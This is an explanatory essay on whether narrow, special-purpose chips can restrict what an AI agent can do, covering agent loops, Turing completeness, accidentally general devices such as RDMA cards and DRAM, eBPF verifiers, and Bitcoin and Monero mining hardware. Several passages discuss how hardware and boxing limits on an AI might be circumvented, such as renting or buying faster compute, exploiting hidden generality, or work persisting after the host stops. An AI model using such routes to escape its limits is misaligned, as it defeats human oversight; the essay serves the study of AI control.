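# Can Narrow, Special-Purpose Hardware Limit What an AI Agent Can Do?

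## What would it mean for a chip to limit an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that runs it in a loop and lets it use tools, such as a command line, a file system or a web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as systems that make plans, work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on their surroundings with little or no human oversight. An agent's model is a very large set of numbers, and producing one word can take billions of multiplications. Most agents therefore depend on accelerators, which are chips or parts of chips that do one class of computation faster, or with less energy, than a general processor.

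Some accelerators are narrower than others. Some multiply matrices well and do little else, some only run trained models, and a few have a single model built permanently into their circuits. An agent on such a chip might be unable to do things that it could do on an ordinary computer. Whether it is depends on what "unable" means and how much of the surrounding equipment counts as "the chip".

### One request, step by step

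*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens when a programmer types a request such as "find and fix this bug" into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a laptop. A program on the laptop assembles a prompt containing instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, the current directory, and finally the programmer's request. The laptop's central processing unit (CPU) does this step, which only involves handling text. The program then sends the prompt over the internet to a server.

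Engineers call this surrounding program the scaffold or harness. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, treats everything that is fixed code rather than model output as part of the scaffold.

On the server, a general-purpose processor turns the text into tokens (integers that stand for words or pieces of words) and passes them to the accelerator, whose memory holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) explains that the accelerator then works in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. During decode, it produces the reply one token at a time and reads the weights again for each new token. The accelerator also keeps intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache, which serves as the model's working memory for the task. For Llama-3.1-70B,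 a model with 70 billion weights, the paper estimates that the KV cache takes up about 160 kilobytes per token. A task history of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 20 gigabytes, on top of roughly 70 gigabytes for the weights at one byte each.

The server returns text, which is either a message for the programmer or a request for a tool call, such as running the project's tests. The accelerator only produces the characters that name a command; the laptop executes it. The harness then appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the server. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for the request "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Each tool call means another round trip. The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call, and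 Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before then.

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way. CPUs retrieve documents, build prompts, execute tools and check results, while graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common accelerators, run the model. The host is the general-purpose processor that sends work to an accelerator and decides what runs next. In the Codex example, two CPUs share that role, one in the server and one in the laptop. One machine can also do all of this work. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) reports experiments in which the tools, the harness and the model ran on a single local machine.

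### From general processors to fixed circuits

A designer can make a chip more efficient by making it less flexible. *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an "AI chip" as one that is fast and efficient on AI calculations "at the expense of low efficiency and speed for other calculations". The gains come from doing many calculations at once, speeding up access to memory, and using less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors. CSET estimated in 2020 that AI chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than CPUs on AI calculations.

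The table runs roughly from the most flexible chips to the least.

| Chip | What the maker fixes | What stays programmable |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | A general set of instructions (add, compare, jump, load, store) | Any program that fits in memory |
| GPU | Thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel | The programs those units run, though work that does not split into parallel parts runs slowly |
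| Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), or the neural engine in a phone | Large blocks of multiply-and-add circuits for matrices | Which model runs, its weights, and the order of operations |
| Field-programmable gate array (FPGA) | A stock of logic blocks and wires | The circuit itself, which the owner can reconfigure after manufacture |
| Single-function application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), such as a Bitcoin miner | The circuit for one calculation | The input data and a few settings |
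| Chip with one model built in | The model's structure and most or all of its weights | The prompt, and little else |

The labels are less precise than they look in a table. An ASIC is any chip whose circuits are fixed for one application when it is made, but that application can be broad or narrow. A TPU is an ASIC that can run many different models, while a Bitcoin miner repeats one calculation. An FPGA is hard to classify because its circuit may be as specialised as a miner's but can be replaced with a different one an hour later.

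Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* states that TPUs "can't run word processors, control rocket engines, or execute bank transactions". This is a stronger claim than CSET's, which describes chips that can do other work, but badly. Distinguishing these two kinds of limit requires some terms from computer science.

### Training, inference and Turing completeness

Training runs examples through a model, measures the errors and adjusts the model's weights to reduce them. Inference runs the model without changing its weights. The bug-fixing task uses the model only for inference, so the weights are the same after a hundred round trips as they were at the start. What the agent learns about the bug is stored in the prompt and in files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also saves notes for later sessions. According to Anthropic, each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these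 notes, whichever comes first. An agent running on a chip that could only do inference could not change its weights there, but it could still keep notes.

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough memory and time. The term is named after the English mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine, now called a Turing machine, with a head that moves along an endless tape of symbols. At each step the head reads one symbol, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and whether it stops. Turing showed that a single machine of this type can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. A programming language or a processor's instruction set is Turing-complete if it can also imitate every Turing machine. No physical chip strictly qualifies, because its memory is finite,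 so engineers use the term for designs that would qualify with unlimited memory.

Arithmetic alone does not get a chip there. In practice, it usually also needs data-dependent control flow, which is the ability to choose the next step, or the number of repetitions, based on values computed during the run. The instruction "Run the tests, and if any fail, edit the code and run them again" requires this ability because nobody knows beforehand how many rounds it will take. A circuit that multiplies a fixed number of matrices in a fixed order lacks this ability and takes the same number of steps whatever values the matrices contain. In Codex, the harness runs the outer loop on a CPU by checking each reply for a tool call.

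Turing completeness also does not guarantee speed. A Turing-complete system may need a million steps for something a CPU does in one. The overhead of a computation is how many times longer it takes, or how much more energy it uses, on hardware not designed for it.

### Limits on kind, speed and access

A chip imposes a limit on kind when it cannot do a computation at all, no matter how long it runs. For example, if the server's accelerator were only a fixed matrix circuit, it could not run a test suite, which is an arbitrary program full of branches and loops. The programmer would not notice this limit, because the tests run on the laptop.

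Now suppose the model runs on an ordinary computer with no accelerator. A CPU can do every multiplication that an accelerator can, so no part of the task is out of reach in principle, but there may be a limit on speed: the computation is too slow or too costly to be useful. Ali and colleagues give a lower bound for the time a model needs per token when it serves one task at a time:

time per token ≥ (size of weights + size of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

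An Nvidia H100 GPU reads 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading 70 gigabytes of weights for each token takes about 21 milliseconds. That caps the output at 48 tokens per second. If fixing the bug takes 20,000 tokens of model output, generating them takes at least seven minutes. With a hundredth of that bandwidth it would take almost twelve hours, and most programmers would have fixed the bug themselves sooner. Slower inference would slow down most of the task, since *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that inference took up 71–98% of the running time of the agents it measured.

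A limit on access has little to do with the chip. Suppose the agent has its fast accelerator back, but its network connection is blocked to everything except the model. If the bug is in an outdated library, the agent has to download the new version to fix it. The download needs hardly any computing power, but the agent fails because it can't reach the machine that has the file. Such limits come from permissions, passwords and missing cables, and they can have gaps. For example, the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, and Bolin warns that other tools have to enforce their own restrictions.

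Some cases are hard to classify. The first chip from Groq, a maker of inference hardware, has 230 megabytes of memory for weights, so a model with 70 billion weights has to be split across hundreds of chips. A single chip cannot hold the model, which looks like a limit on kind. But the model runs very quickly on enough chips joined by fast links, so the obstacle is access to those other chips. If the single chip could fetch the weights piece by piece from slow storage, the obstacle would be speed.

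A computation that would take a thousand years is impossible in practice, but this still counts as a limit on speed because more chips, better software or a more efficient method can shorten the time. None of these would help a circuit that lacks the necessary operation altogether.

### The chip, the machine and everything it can reach

Google's claim about word processors is about the TPU chip, but nobody runs a TPU by itself. A host computer streams data into the chip's input queue and collects the results from its output queue. In the current TPU7x generation, each host connects to four chips. Google Cloud rents out this combination as a virtual machine that runs Linux and gives the customer full administrative rights, "so you can run arbitrary code". A word processor and the test suite would therefore both run on the host, in the same machine as the TPU.

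The boundary can also include everything the machine can reach, such as the programmer's laptop, a code-hosting website, a rented server, or another agent. Offloading means sending part of a computation to another processor or machine. In the Codex example, the laptop normally offloads inference to a server.

An accelerator may thus be unable to run the test suite even though the machine around it can. Stripping the host down to a bare controller with no operating system might leave the whole machine unable to run the tests, but the laptop at the other end of the connection still could. Speed limits also depend on what the agent can reach, because an agent on a slow chip may be able to rent a fast one. A computer with no connections can reach nothing beyond itself, at least in theory.

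### Where the idea comes from

The idea of restraining an AI through its hardware predates today's agents. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) describes "stunting", which means limiting a system's intellectual faculties or its access to information, for instance by running it on hardware that is "slow or short on memory". An AI that is stunted too little may be clever enough to work out how to make itself more intelligent, while one that is stunted too much is "just another piece of dumb software". Even if one system were safely stunted, other people could still build one without the same limits. Bostrom concluded that hardware limits might serve as an auxiliary measure during development, for example to slow the growth of a system's abilities while its makers test it.

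The book treats "boxing", which confines a system and restricts its channels to the outside world, as a separate method. One of Bostrom's examples shows how hard it can be to identify every channel. A computer with no network connection and no robotic arms might still send radio signals by moving electrons through its circuits in particular patterns. A metal mesh around the machine would block the signals, but only if someone had thought to install it. In the terms used above, boxing limits access and slow hardware limits speed. Neither limits kind, since the slow computer Bostrom had in mind is still a general one.

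Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, proposed numerical limits for stunting a generally intelligent AI. They would hold its working memory, processing and operations per second to roughly human levels, and they judged more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, partly because a compressed copy of English Wikipedia takes up about 12. The storage figure is now out of date, since the weights of the 70-billion-weight model above would take up seven times that limit. Their caveats have held up better. They warned that a system with limited hardware could still reason better than people, if not faster, and that the hardware cap "is not a real restriction" if the AI can buy computing power online. They had to assume that separate software safeguards would prevent such purchases.

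Governments turned to hardware for more practical reasons. CSET argued that software, datasets and algorithms are poor targets for export controls. The most advanced AI chips, however, came from a supply chain concentrated in the United States and a few allied democracies. Export controls restrict who can obtain fast chips but don't change the chips. Some later proposals would build the restriction into the chip or its networking.

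## Why do devices built for one job so often turn out to be general computers?

A chip limits the kinds of computation an agent can do only if nobody can get the missing kinds out of it indirectly. Its intended purpose is weak evidence that nobody can. Researchers have made network cards run loops and ordinary memory chips do logic without altering the hardware. This keeps happening because general computation needs only three ingredients, and a useful device tends to have one or two of them already.

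### The three ingredients

*Loops and infinity*, a chapter of an online textbook on the theory of computation, starts from a programming language with a single operation, NAND, which outputs 0 if both of its input bits are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. A program in this language is a list of NAND steps that run once, from top to bottom, so it is equivalent to a circuit of NAND gates. With enough gates, such a circuit can compute any function of a fixed number of bits.

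A circuit is limited because it takes a fixed number of input bits. For example, the chapter's circuit for checking whether a string of five bits contains an odd number of 1s repeats a two-bit circuit four times. Six bits need a fifth copy, and no single circuit handles strings of every length, although a child could follow the general rule with pencil and paper. A circuit also always finishes its computation.

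The chapter then adds an array, a row of memory cells that the program can read and write by position. It also adds an instruction on the last line that checks two bits the program has just computed. Depending on those bits, the program either halts or jumps back to the first line, and it can shift its position in the array by one as it jumps. The language can then compute everything that a Turing machine can, and hence everything that Python or C can. The ingredients of a general computer are therefore memory that the device can read and write, a choice that depends on data, and repetition.

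A device needs very little to be a general computer because the rule table of a Turing machine is small and fixed, and a modest number of NAND gates can compute it. All the generality comes from running this small circuit repeatedly on a memory that holds the program. One extra feature can therefore turn a single-purpose device into one that can, in principle, compute anything computable.

### A network card that makes decisions

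Many data centres use network cards with remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read or write another server's memory without using the second server's CPU. The cards accept a few commands for moving data, such as read, write, send and receive, but have no command for "if" or "repeat". In *RDMA is Turing complete, we just did not know it yet!*, Reda, Canini and colleagues (2021) built both from commands that Mellanox's standard ConnectX cards already had. They did this partly because a card with its own processors cost $2,340 at the time, while a standard card of the same speed cost $410.

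The construction depends on the card being able to write to the memory that holds its commands. The server's CPU puts them in a queue in the server's ordinary memory, and the card fetches them from there. One command can therefore change a later one before the card fetches it.

The command that makes the change is compare-and-swap. It compares the value at some address with an expected value, and puts a new value there only if the two match. Programmers normally use it to stop two machines from changing the same record at once. Reda and colleagues used it for the instruction "if x equals y, answer 1, otherwise answer 0":

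1. The CPU queues three commands: a compare-and-swap, a command to do nothing, and a command that sends back an answer. The answer starts out as 0.
2. The do-nothing command has an identification field that makes no difference to what the card does. The program puts x there, so the memory at that address now holds "do nothing, x".
3. The expected value in the compare-and-swap is "do nothing, y", and its new value is the code for "write".
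4. If x equals y, the swap succeeds. The do-nothing command becomes a write, which changes the answer to 1. If x and y differ, the command still does nothing.
5. The card sends the answer.

The card normally fetches several commands ahead of time, and a command it has already fetched would not include the change. Two further commands solve this problem. "Wait" holds the queue until an earlier command has finished, and "enable" lets the card fetch the next ones. Fetching one at a time is slower because each additional command takes 0.54 microseconds instead of 0.17.

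The loop also relies on the queue being circular and on the card not erasing commands after running them. A wait and an enable at the end of the queue make the card run the same commands again. The card numbers its commands with counters that only go up, so each pass must also increase the numbers stored in the loop's own wait and enable commands. The loop ends when a successful comparison rewrites a command so that it no longer signals when it has finished. The next pass waits for that signal, so it never starts.

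The fastest card that Reda and colleagues measured, a ConnectX-6, ran about 112 million simple data-moving commands per second. Decisions run at a much lower rate. The older ConnectX-5 that they used for their experiments could do 63 million writes per second but only 700,000 "if" constructs, one-ninetieth as many, or 300,000 passes of a loop that restarts itself.

The trick was still worth using because the alternatives were a second trip across the network or a request to a busy CPU. Reda and colleagues tested it on Memcached, which keeps data in memory and returns an item when another machine sends its key. Reads through the card had up to 2.6 times lower latency than reads through the server's CPU, and up to 1.7 times lower than reads that took two network trips. When sixteen other clients were loading the CPU, the 99th-percentile latency was 35 times lower.

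The host's CPU still has to create the queues, write the program into them, and register which regions of memory the card may access, each protected by a key. Reda and colleagues also changed the card's firmware settings to free the identification field for x, and they added about 700 lines of code to Memcached. Once the program was in place, the card could run it alone. The card kept answering requests after they killed Memcached, and even after they deliberately crashed the operating system. Stopping the host's software therefore does not always stop work that the host has already placed on another device. The card's own rate limiters could still limit the program's speed, since they apply to a queue even when it is stuck in an endless loop.

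The experiments used short programs, one that looked up an entry in a table and another that went through a linked list. The claim that the card can run any other program rests on a proof sketch by Reda and colleagues that its commands can imitate a single instruction of an ordinary processor.

### Copying data is enough

The x86 processors found in most PCs and servers have an instruction called "mov", which copies a value from one place to another and does no arithmetic or comparison. In 2013, Dolan proved in *mov is Turing-complete* that a program made only of mov instructions, plus one jump from the end back to the start, can simulate any Turing machine.

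A program can check whether two symbols are the same by overwriting memory, if each symbol is the address of a memory cell. It stores 0 at the first address, stores 1 at the second, and then reads the first address. The result is 1 if the addresses are the same, because the second store replaced the 0, and 0 if they differ. The program then uses this result as an index to select one of two values from a table.

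Dolan's program runs every copy instruction in the same order on each pass. When a rule of the simulated machine does not apply, the copies change nothing. The program halts by reading from an invalid address, which crashes it. The lack of a branch instruction is therefore poor evidence that a chip cannot make decisions. It may need only a way to select between two stored values and something to repeat the process.

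The writer Gwern keeps a catalogue of such discoveries, *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, and argues that almost any sufficiently complex system will turn out to be Turing-complete "unless carefully engineered otherwise". The entries include the x86 circuitry that handles requests for missing pages of memory, the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, and PowerPoint animations, if someone keeps clicking on the only active one. Gwern also lists warning signs that a system may be Turing-complete, including search-and-replace rules, cells that change according to their neighbours, and operations whose running time is hard to predict.

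CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, became capable of general computation in stages. Earlier constructions needed a person to click the mouse mechanically to advance each step. By February 2026, according to Gwern, the Chrome browser no longer needed the clicks, and someone had built an x86 processor in CSS.

The catalogue is good evidence that accidental generality is common, but it cannot show how common, because it collects successes rather than failed attempts. Most entries are also software or obscure features of processors that were already general-purpose. The catalogue does include a few near misses. Whole-number arithmetic is Turing-complete with addition and multiplication, but not with addition alone. The image format JPEG XL can run a simple pattern-generating rule that is Turing-complete on an unlimited grid, but the format seems to cut images into squares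 of at most 1,024 pixels, which severely limits what the rule can compute.

### Memory chips that do logic

Ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, is a harder test than mov because it isn't meant to compute. Each bit is a small charge on a capacitor. To read a row, the chip connects the row's capacitors to wires that run along the columns, and an amplifier on each column turns the slight voltage change into a full 1 or 0. If a controller sends commands faster than the manufacturer allows, several rows connect at once. Their charges mix in each column, and the amplifier outputs whichever value most of the cells held. If three rows connect and one is filled with 0s, the result is 1 only when the other two both hold 1, which is the logical operation AND.

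Yüksel, Tuğrul and colleagues (2024), in *Functionally-Complete Boolean Logic in Real DRAM Chips*, added the missing operation, NOT. The two ends of an amplifier carry opposite values, so connecting a second row to the opposite end from the first fills it with the first row's inverse. AND and NOT together are enough to build any fixed circuit. On unmodified chips, NOT gave the right result 98.37% of the time on average, and sixteen-input versions of AND, OR, NAND and NOR were right about 95% of the time. At 95% per step, a chain of a hundred steps with independent errors would be right less than 1% of the time, so a practical system has to find the more reliable columns and use only those.

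The capability also varies by manufacturer. All the tested modules from SK Hynix could do every operation, Samsung's could do only NOT, and Micron's could do none. No manufacturer advertises the capability, and none is obliged to keep it in the next generation of chips.

Language models are an attractive use of in-memory computing because producing each token involves multiplying large stored matrices by a vector, and doing this in memory avoids moving the weights. In *MVDRAM*, Kubo, Tokuda and colleagues (2025) ran these multiplications on four standard memory modules. At best, with two-bit weights and one-bit inputs, a multiplication was 7.29 times faster than on a CPU. The whole 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model ran 2.18 times faster with two-bit weights and 1.31 times faster with four-bit weights.

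The memory ran the model with help from a processor, which computed the steps that need all the values at once, such as normalisation, and selected the sequence of memory commands to match the bits of each input vector. The system also needs a memory controller that can issue commands with the forbidden timing. Kubo and colleagues say that unmodified DRAM cannot implement Turing-complete logic because NOT does not work within a single section of these chips. Fixing NOT would not be enough, because a memory chip cannot select its own next command. In Yüksel and colleagues' experiments, an external FPGA board issued every command.

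A more recent paper, *PuDGhost* (Tokuda, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026), reports another obstacle. In tests on 96 SK Hynix chips, data with no part in a calculation could corrupt the result. Values in neighbouring rows shifted the share of 1s in the output by up to 10%, and values in other columns computing at the same time shifted it by up to 48%. Screening the columns more carefully and placing rows with fixed contents between the working rows reduced the error in matrix-vector multiplication by a factor of 413. The interference is therefore manageable, but managing it takes up some memory and requires a lot of testing.

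The table shows where each device gets its ingredients.

| Device | Memory it can rewrite | Choice that depends on data | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuit, run once | None | Can select between values | None |
| x86 "mov" | The computer's memory | A store, a second store and a read | One added jump |
| RDMA network card | The server's memory | Compare-and-swap on a later command | The circular queue |
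| DRAM chip | Its own rows | External controller | External controller |

### Does Turing completeness rule out limits?

The proofs of Turing-completeness show that someone who can write a device's instructions, and who has enough memory and unlimited time, can make it compute anything computable. They don't show that every moderately complex chip is Turing-complete, or that a Turing-complete chip can do anything. Hardware could therefore still limit an AI agent by restricting its ability to write instructions, its memory or its computing time.

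The proofs explicitly assume unlimited memory. Moore's *Proof Pearl* describes a machine-checked proof for a simple, "unbounded" processor model. Dolan assumed an infinite tape and noted that a real machine's address space would limit it. This limit often makes no practical difference for a device with a few gigabytes, but a chip with a few kilobytes cannot hold a large codebase, however cleverly someone programs it. The network card avoided the problem by using its server's memory, which came to 128 gigabytes in the experiments. A shortage of memory therefore limits the kinds of task a chip can do, unless it can borrow memory from elsewhere.

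Proofs that a device is a general computer ignore how fast it runs. Theorists usually count a slowdown as small if it is polynomial, which includes squaring the number of steps, so a job of a million steps could become a job of a million million. *Complexity Theory* (Arora and Barak, 2007) uses this standard when it states that Turing machines can apparently simulate every physically realisable computer "with very little loss of efficiency". The network card's slowdown is milder. At 700,000 "if" constructs per second, it would take about 24 minutes to make a billion decisions, while one core of an ordinary server CPU needs something like a second. An agent could in principle run a test suite this way, but it would be too slow to be of much use.

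Turing completeness also has nothing to do with what a machine can access. Dolan's proof, for example, covers only what a machine can calculate and leaves out input and output.

Gwern replies that hidden generality helps attackers get past barriers. For example, attackers combined the compression operations of the JBIG2 image format into a small virtual computer, which they used to hack dissidents. The attack also needed an ordinary bug that let the operations write outside the memory reserved for the image. The virtual computer made that bug far more useful because the attackers could calculate what to do next from inside the target. A system without the bug could have run the same virtual computer harmlessly.

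In the JBIG2 case, the attackers could supply instructions just by supplying an image, because the software treated parts of it as steps to carry out. But with the network card, a program has to get into the queues, and the memory keys exist to prevent unauthorised access to them. An agent whose model runs on an accelerator does not automatically control the accelerator's commands. Whether its text can reach a command queue depends on the harness, tools and permissions around it.

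The proofs do not apply to a fixed circuit without loops or writable memory. Such a circuit with a thousand gates computes one finite function and always gives the same output for the same input. No software can remove this limit on what the circuit itself can compute, but a larger machine built around the circuit can easily escape it. The rule table of a Turing machine is also a fixed circuit, and it becomes a general computer once something stores its output and feeds it back in. An accelerator's host computer routinely does this, and a language model that takes its own output as input also has a feedback path.

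### Designs that avoid generality on purpose

Engineers sometimes want a system that is not Turing-complete, because they can prove more about it. Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether the program will ever stop. In a weaker language, a checker may be able to guarantee that each program stops and uses a limited amount of memory. A simple query language also makes it easier for a database to rewrite a query into a faster equivalent.

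eBPF, a widely used example, lets people load small programs into the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) dates it to kernel version 3.18, in December 2014. An endless loop in the kernel could freeze the whole computer, so a component called the verifier checks every program before it runs and rejects any it cannot show to be safe.

At first the verifier accepted no loops. According to eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, a programmer who wanted to do something ten times had the compiler write it out ten times, which only worked if the number was known beforehand. Version 5.3 of the kernel allowed bounded loops, but the verifier checks them by working through every repetition, so it can quickly reach its limit on how much it will check. A network packet's length is a 16-bit number, so a loop over the packet's bytes could run up to 65,535 times,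 and the verifier has to check every repetition. eBPF Docs recommends scanning only the first hundred bytes or so, which is usually enough, though the program will miss anything further in.

According to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023), most programs never reach the verifier's limit of a million states, but developers of advanced ones, such as the networking project Cilium, regularly have to rearrange their code to satisfy it. The kernel's developers have responded by loosening the rules. Version 5.17 added a helper function (ready-made kernel code that eBPF programs can call) that repeats a step up to about eight million times. Version 6.4 added iterators, for which the verifier checks two cases instead of every repetition. Programs still have to finish, but not necessarily soon.

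In *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023), Jia, Sahu and colleagues argue that this compromise makes programmers work hard to fit the verifier's limits without giving them the promised safety. Helper functions let programs get around the restrictions on what they can express, but some of these functions are unsafe. A program that passes every check can use them to break all the guarantees the checks were meant to provide.

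*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) describes a different approach, in which programmers write extensions in Rust, a general-purpose language, without a separate verifier. The system enforces termination while the program runs. This simplifies the code, but makes the kernel's safety depend on the Rust compiler and on more run-time mechanisms.

A hardware designer can get the verifier's guarantee more simply by leaving out any path from a circuit's output back to its input, which leaves no loop to check and no helper function to exploit. But the circuit then cannot decide when to run again or on what data, so a practical machine needs another component, usually a general-purpose processor, to make those decisions.

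## What do Bitcoin miners and Google's TPUs show about narrow chips?

Bitcoin mining chips are closer to a fixed circuit than almost any other mass-produced chip. Engineers have improved them for more than a decade, and they still do only one calculation. Google's first TPUs only ran trained neural networks, but the second generation could also train them, and researchers have since used TPUs for physics. TPUs broadened mostly because neural networks keep changing, while Bitcoin's calculation stays the same.

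### One calculation, repeated

Bitcoin is a digital currency that records payments in a chain of blocks. To add a block and earn new coins, a miner has to find a suitable number, called a nonce. Taylor (2017), in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, reduces the search to a short loop. The miner adds one to the nonce, puts it in the block's header, runs the header through SHA-256 twice, and stops if the result is below a target. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns data into a fixed-length number that looks random. Nobody knows a much better method than trying one nonce after another, and in 2017 a block took about 2<sup>71</sup> attempts on average.

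SHA-256 consists of 64 rounds of additions, bit rotations and simple logic on 32-bit numbers. The rounds are the same for every input, so a designer can give each one its own circuit and arrange the circuits like an assembly line. Each hash moves forward one stage per clock cycle while the next nonce enters behind it, so a finished hash comes out every cycle. Many mining chips work this way. Others, such as BitFury's, save space by sending the hash through the same circuit repeatedly.

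A mining chip cannot run other programs because it has nowhere to store one. The design document of RandomX, a rival mining algorithm, notes that a CPU accepts both data and code that determines what happens to the data. A hash circuit accepts only data. It has a loop and makes one decision, whether to report a nonce, but nothing left over from one attempt can change what the chip does on the next. The trick that worked on network cards, overwriting a later command, would not work on a hash circuit because it has no commands.

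A host could still misuse the chip as a lookup table by finding one header that gives a hit and another that doesn't, then sending whichever one stands for the answer it wants. But the host must already have worked out the answer to know which header to send.

The limit on kind applies to the hashing chips, not to the whole mining machine. A nonce has only 32 bits, so a fast modern miner would get through all 4.3 billion values in a few microseconds, and then another part of the header has to change. A small general-purpose computer on the control board fetches new work over the network and sends it to the chips.

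### From CPUs to ASICs

Bitcoin mining started on ordinary CPUs in January 2009. GPU mining software appeared in the autumn of 2010, open-source FPGA designs in June 2011, and the first ASIC miners in January 2013. The table gives an example of each stage, and its last column gives the energy needed to compute a terahash (a trillion hashes). The figures for the first five machines come from Taylor, except the CPU's power, which is Intel's rating for the chip before miners overclocked it. The last row comes from TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Unveils S23 Bitcoin Miner Touting 9.5 J/TH Efficiency* (2025).

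| Hardware | Hashes per second | Power | Joules per terahash |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU: Intel Core i7-990X | 33 million | 130 W or more | About 4 million |
| GPU: AMD Radeon 7970 | 675 million | About 200 W | About 300,000 |
| FPGA: board with four chips | 860 million | 39 W | 45,000 |
| Early ASIC: ASICMiner USB stick | 330 million | 2.5 W | 7,600 |
| Later ASIC: Bitmain Antminer S9 | 13.5 trillion | 1,323 W | 98 |
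| Recent ASIC: Bitmain Antminer S23 Hydro | 580 trillion | 5,510 W | 9.5 |

The S23 needs liquid cooling to reach its efficiency figure. According to ViaBTC's *Best Bitcoin Miners in 2026*, a leading air-cooled machine needs 13.5 joules per terahash.

Not all of this progress comes from specialisation. The step from the GPU to the first ASICs is the best evidence for what specialisation can do. The ASIC needed a fortieth of the energy even though its maker used a 130-nanometre manufacturing process, roughly ten years older than the GPU's 28-nanometre one.

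The next factor of 800, from the USB stick to the S23, owes much more to better manufacturing. Fidelity's *How Bitdeer Is Transforming Bitcoin Mining Machines* reports that mining chips have kept mostly the same blueprint since 2014 and that design changes have brought only incremental gains. Taylor also credits very low operating voltages. GPUs and CPUs benefit from better manufacturing too, so narrowness explains only part of the difference between a 2011 CPU and a 2025 miner.

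A GPU can still compute every hash that an ASIC can, but miners stopped using GPUs because the electricity came to cost more than the coins were worth. Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes, however much hardware people add, so miners with older hardware earned a smaller share of the coins as competitors added faster ASICs. Taylor calculated that, at the average rate at which difficulty had grown up to 2017, a machine earned more than half of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months.

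### What mining companies could reuse for AI

Several Bitcoin mining companies have moved into AI, which tests in practice how narrow their chips are. In 2024 Core Scientific, a large American miner, signed twelve-year contracts to host about 200 megawatts of equipment for CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI. CoreWeave supplied the GPUs, and Core Scientific supplied the sites, buildings and grid connections. Even the buildings needed converting, because AI servers require faster networks and more dependable power than mining machines do.

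Miners had spent years collecting these assets. Taylor describes how they moved from their homes into warehouses with cheap industrial electricity, and later into purpose-built data centres where land, power and cooling cost little. Unlike these facilities, the mining chips depend on SHA-256. They cannot multiply matrices, so their owners can only keep mining with them, sell them to another miner or scrap them.

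CoreWeave, by contrast, started in 2017 by mining Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, which people mined on GPUs at the time. It could later rent out the same kind of chip for graphics and AI. GPUs were less efficient at hashing than specialized chips, but they were still useful when hashing stopped being profitable.

### A mining algorithm that needs a CPU

The developers of Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, wanted people to be able to mine it on ordinary computers. In March 2018, two manufacturers announced ASICs for the algorithm Monero then used, including Bitmain's Antminer X3, according to the news site CriptoNoticias. Monero's developers responded effectively by changing the algorithm, since such a change makes a fixed circuit useless but requires only new software on a CPU.

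In 2019 Monero adopted RandomX, which is meant to make specialised chips pointless in the first place. Each attempt at a hash consists of running random programs:

1. The algorithm uses the block's data to generate a string of random bytes. Any eight bytes form a valid instruction, so the string is automatically a program, 256 instructions long.
2. A virtual machine, which is a simulated processor, runs the program 2,048 times in a loop.
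3. The result determines the next random program, and so on for eight programs.
4. A conventional hash function condenses the final state into the answer.

One attempt takes about 4.2 million instructions, compared with a few thousand operations for a Bitcoin hash. Some of the instructions are divisions and square roots on high-precision numbers, which need complicated circuits. The program reads from a table of about two gigabytes, too large to fit comfortably on a chip, and writes to a smaller area that fits in a CPU's fast internal memory. It also has branches that depend on values computed during the run, each with a 1-in-256 chance of jumping. The designers made endless loops impossible, so every program finishes.

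A chip maker might leave out an instruction that needs a lot of circuitry, such as division, and have the chip skip programs that use it. The chain of eight programs is meant to prevent this, because nobody can know what the second program contains before running the first. If a cut-down chip could handle half of all programs, it would complete only one chain in 256 and waste its work on the others.

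Howard Chu, who first proposed random programs for Monero, told FXStreet (2019) that anyone building an ASIC would have to "basically reimplement an entire CPU". Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019), a report by security auditors, explains that each of these features takes up extra space on an ASIC, which reduces the chip's advantage.

Bitmain began selling a RandomX miner, the Antminer X5, in September 2023. Riccardo Spagni, formerly Monero's lead developer, said it was a board with several CPUs based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, rather than an ASIC. He thought it would probably have some minor uses outside mining, which a Bitcoin chip could not have.

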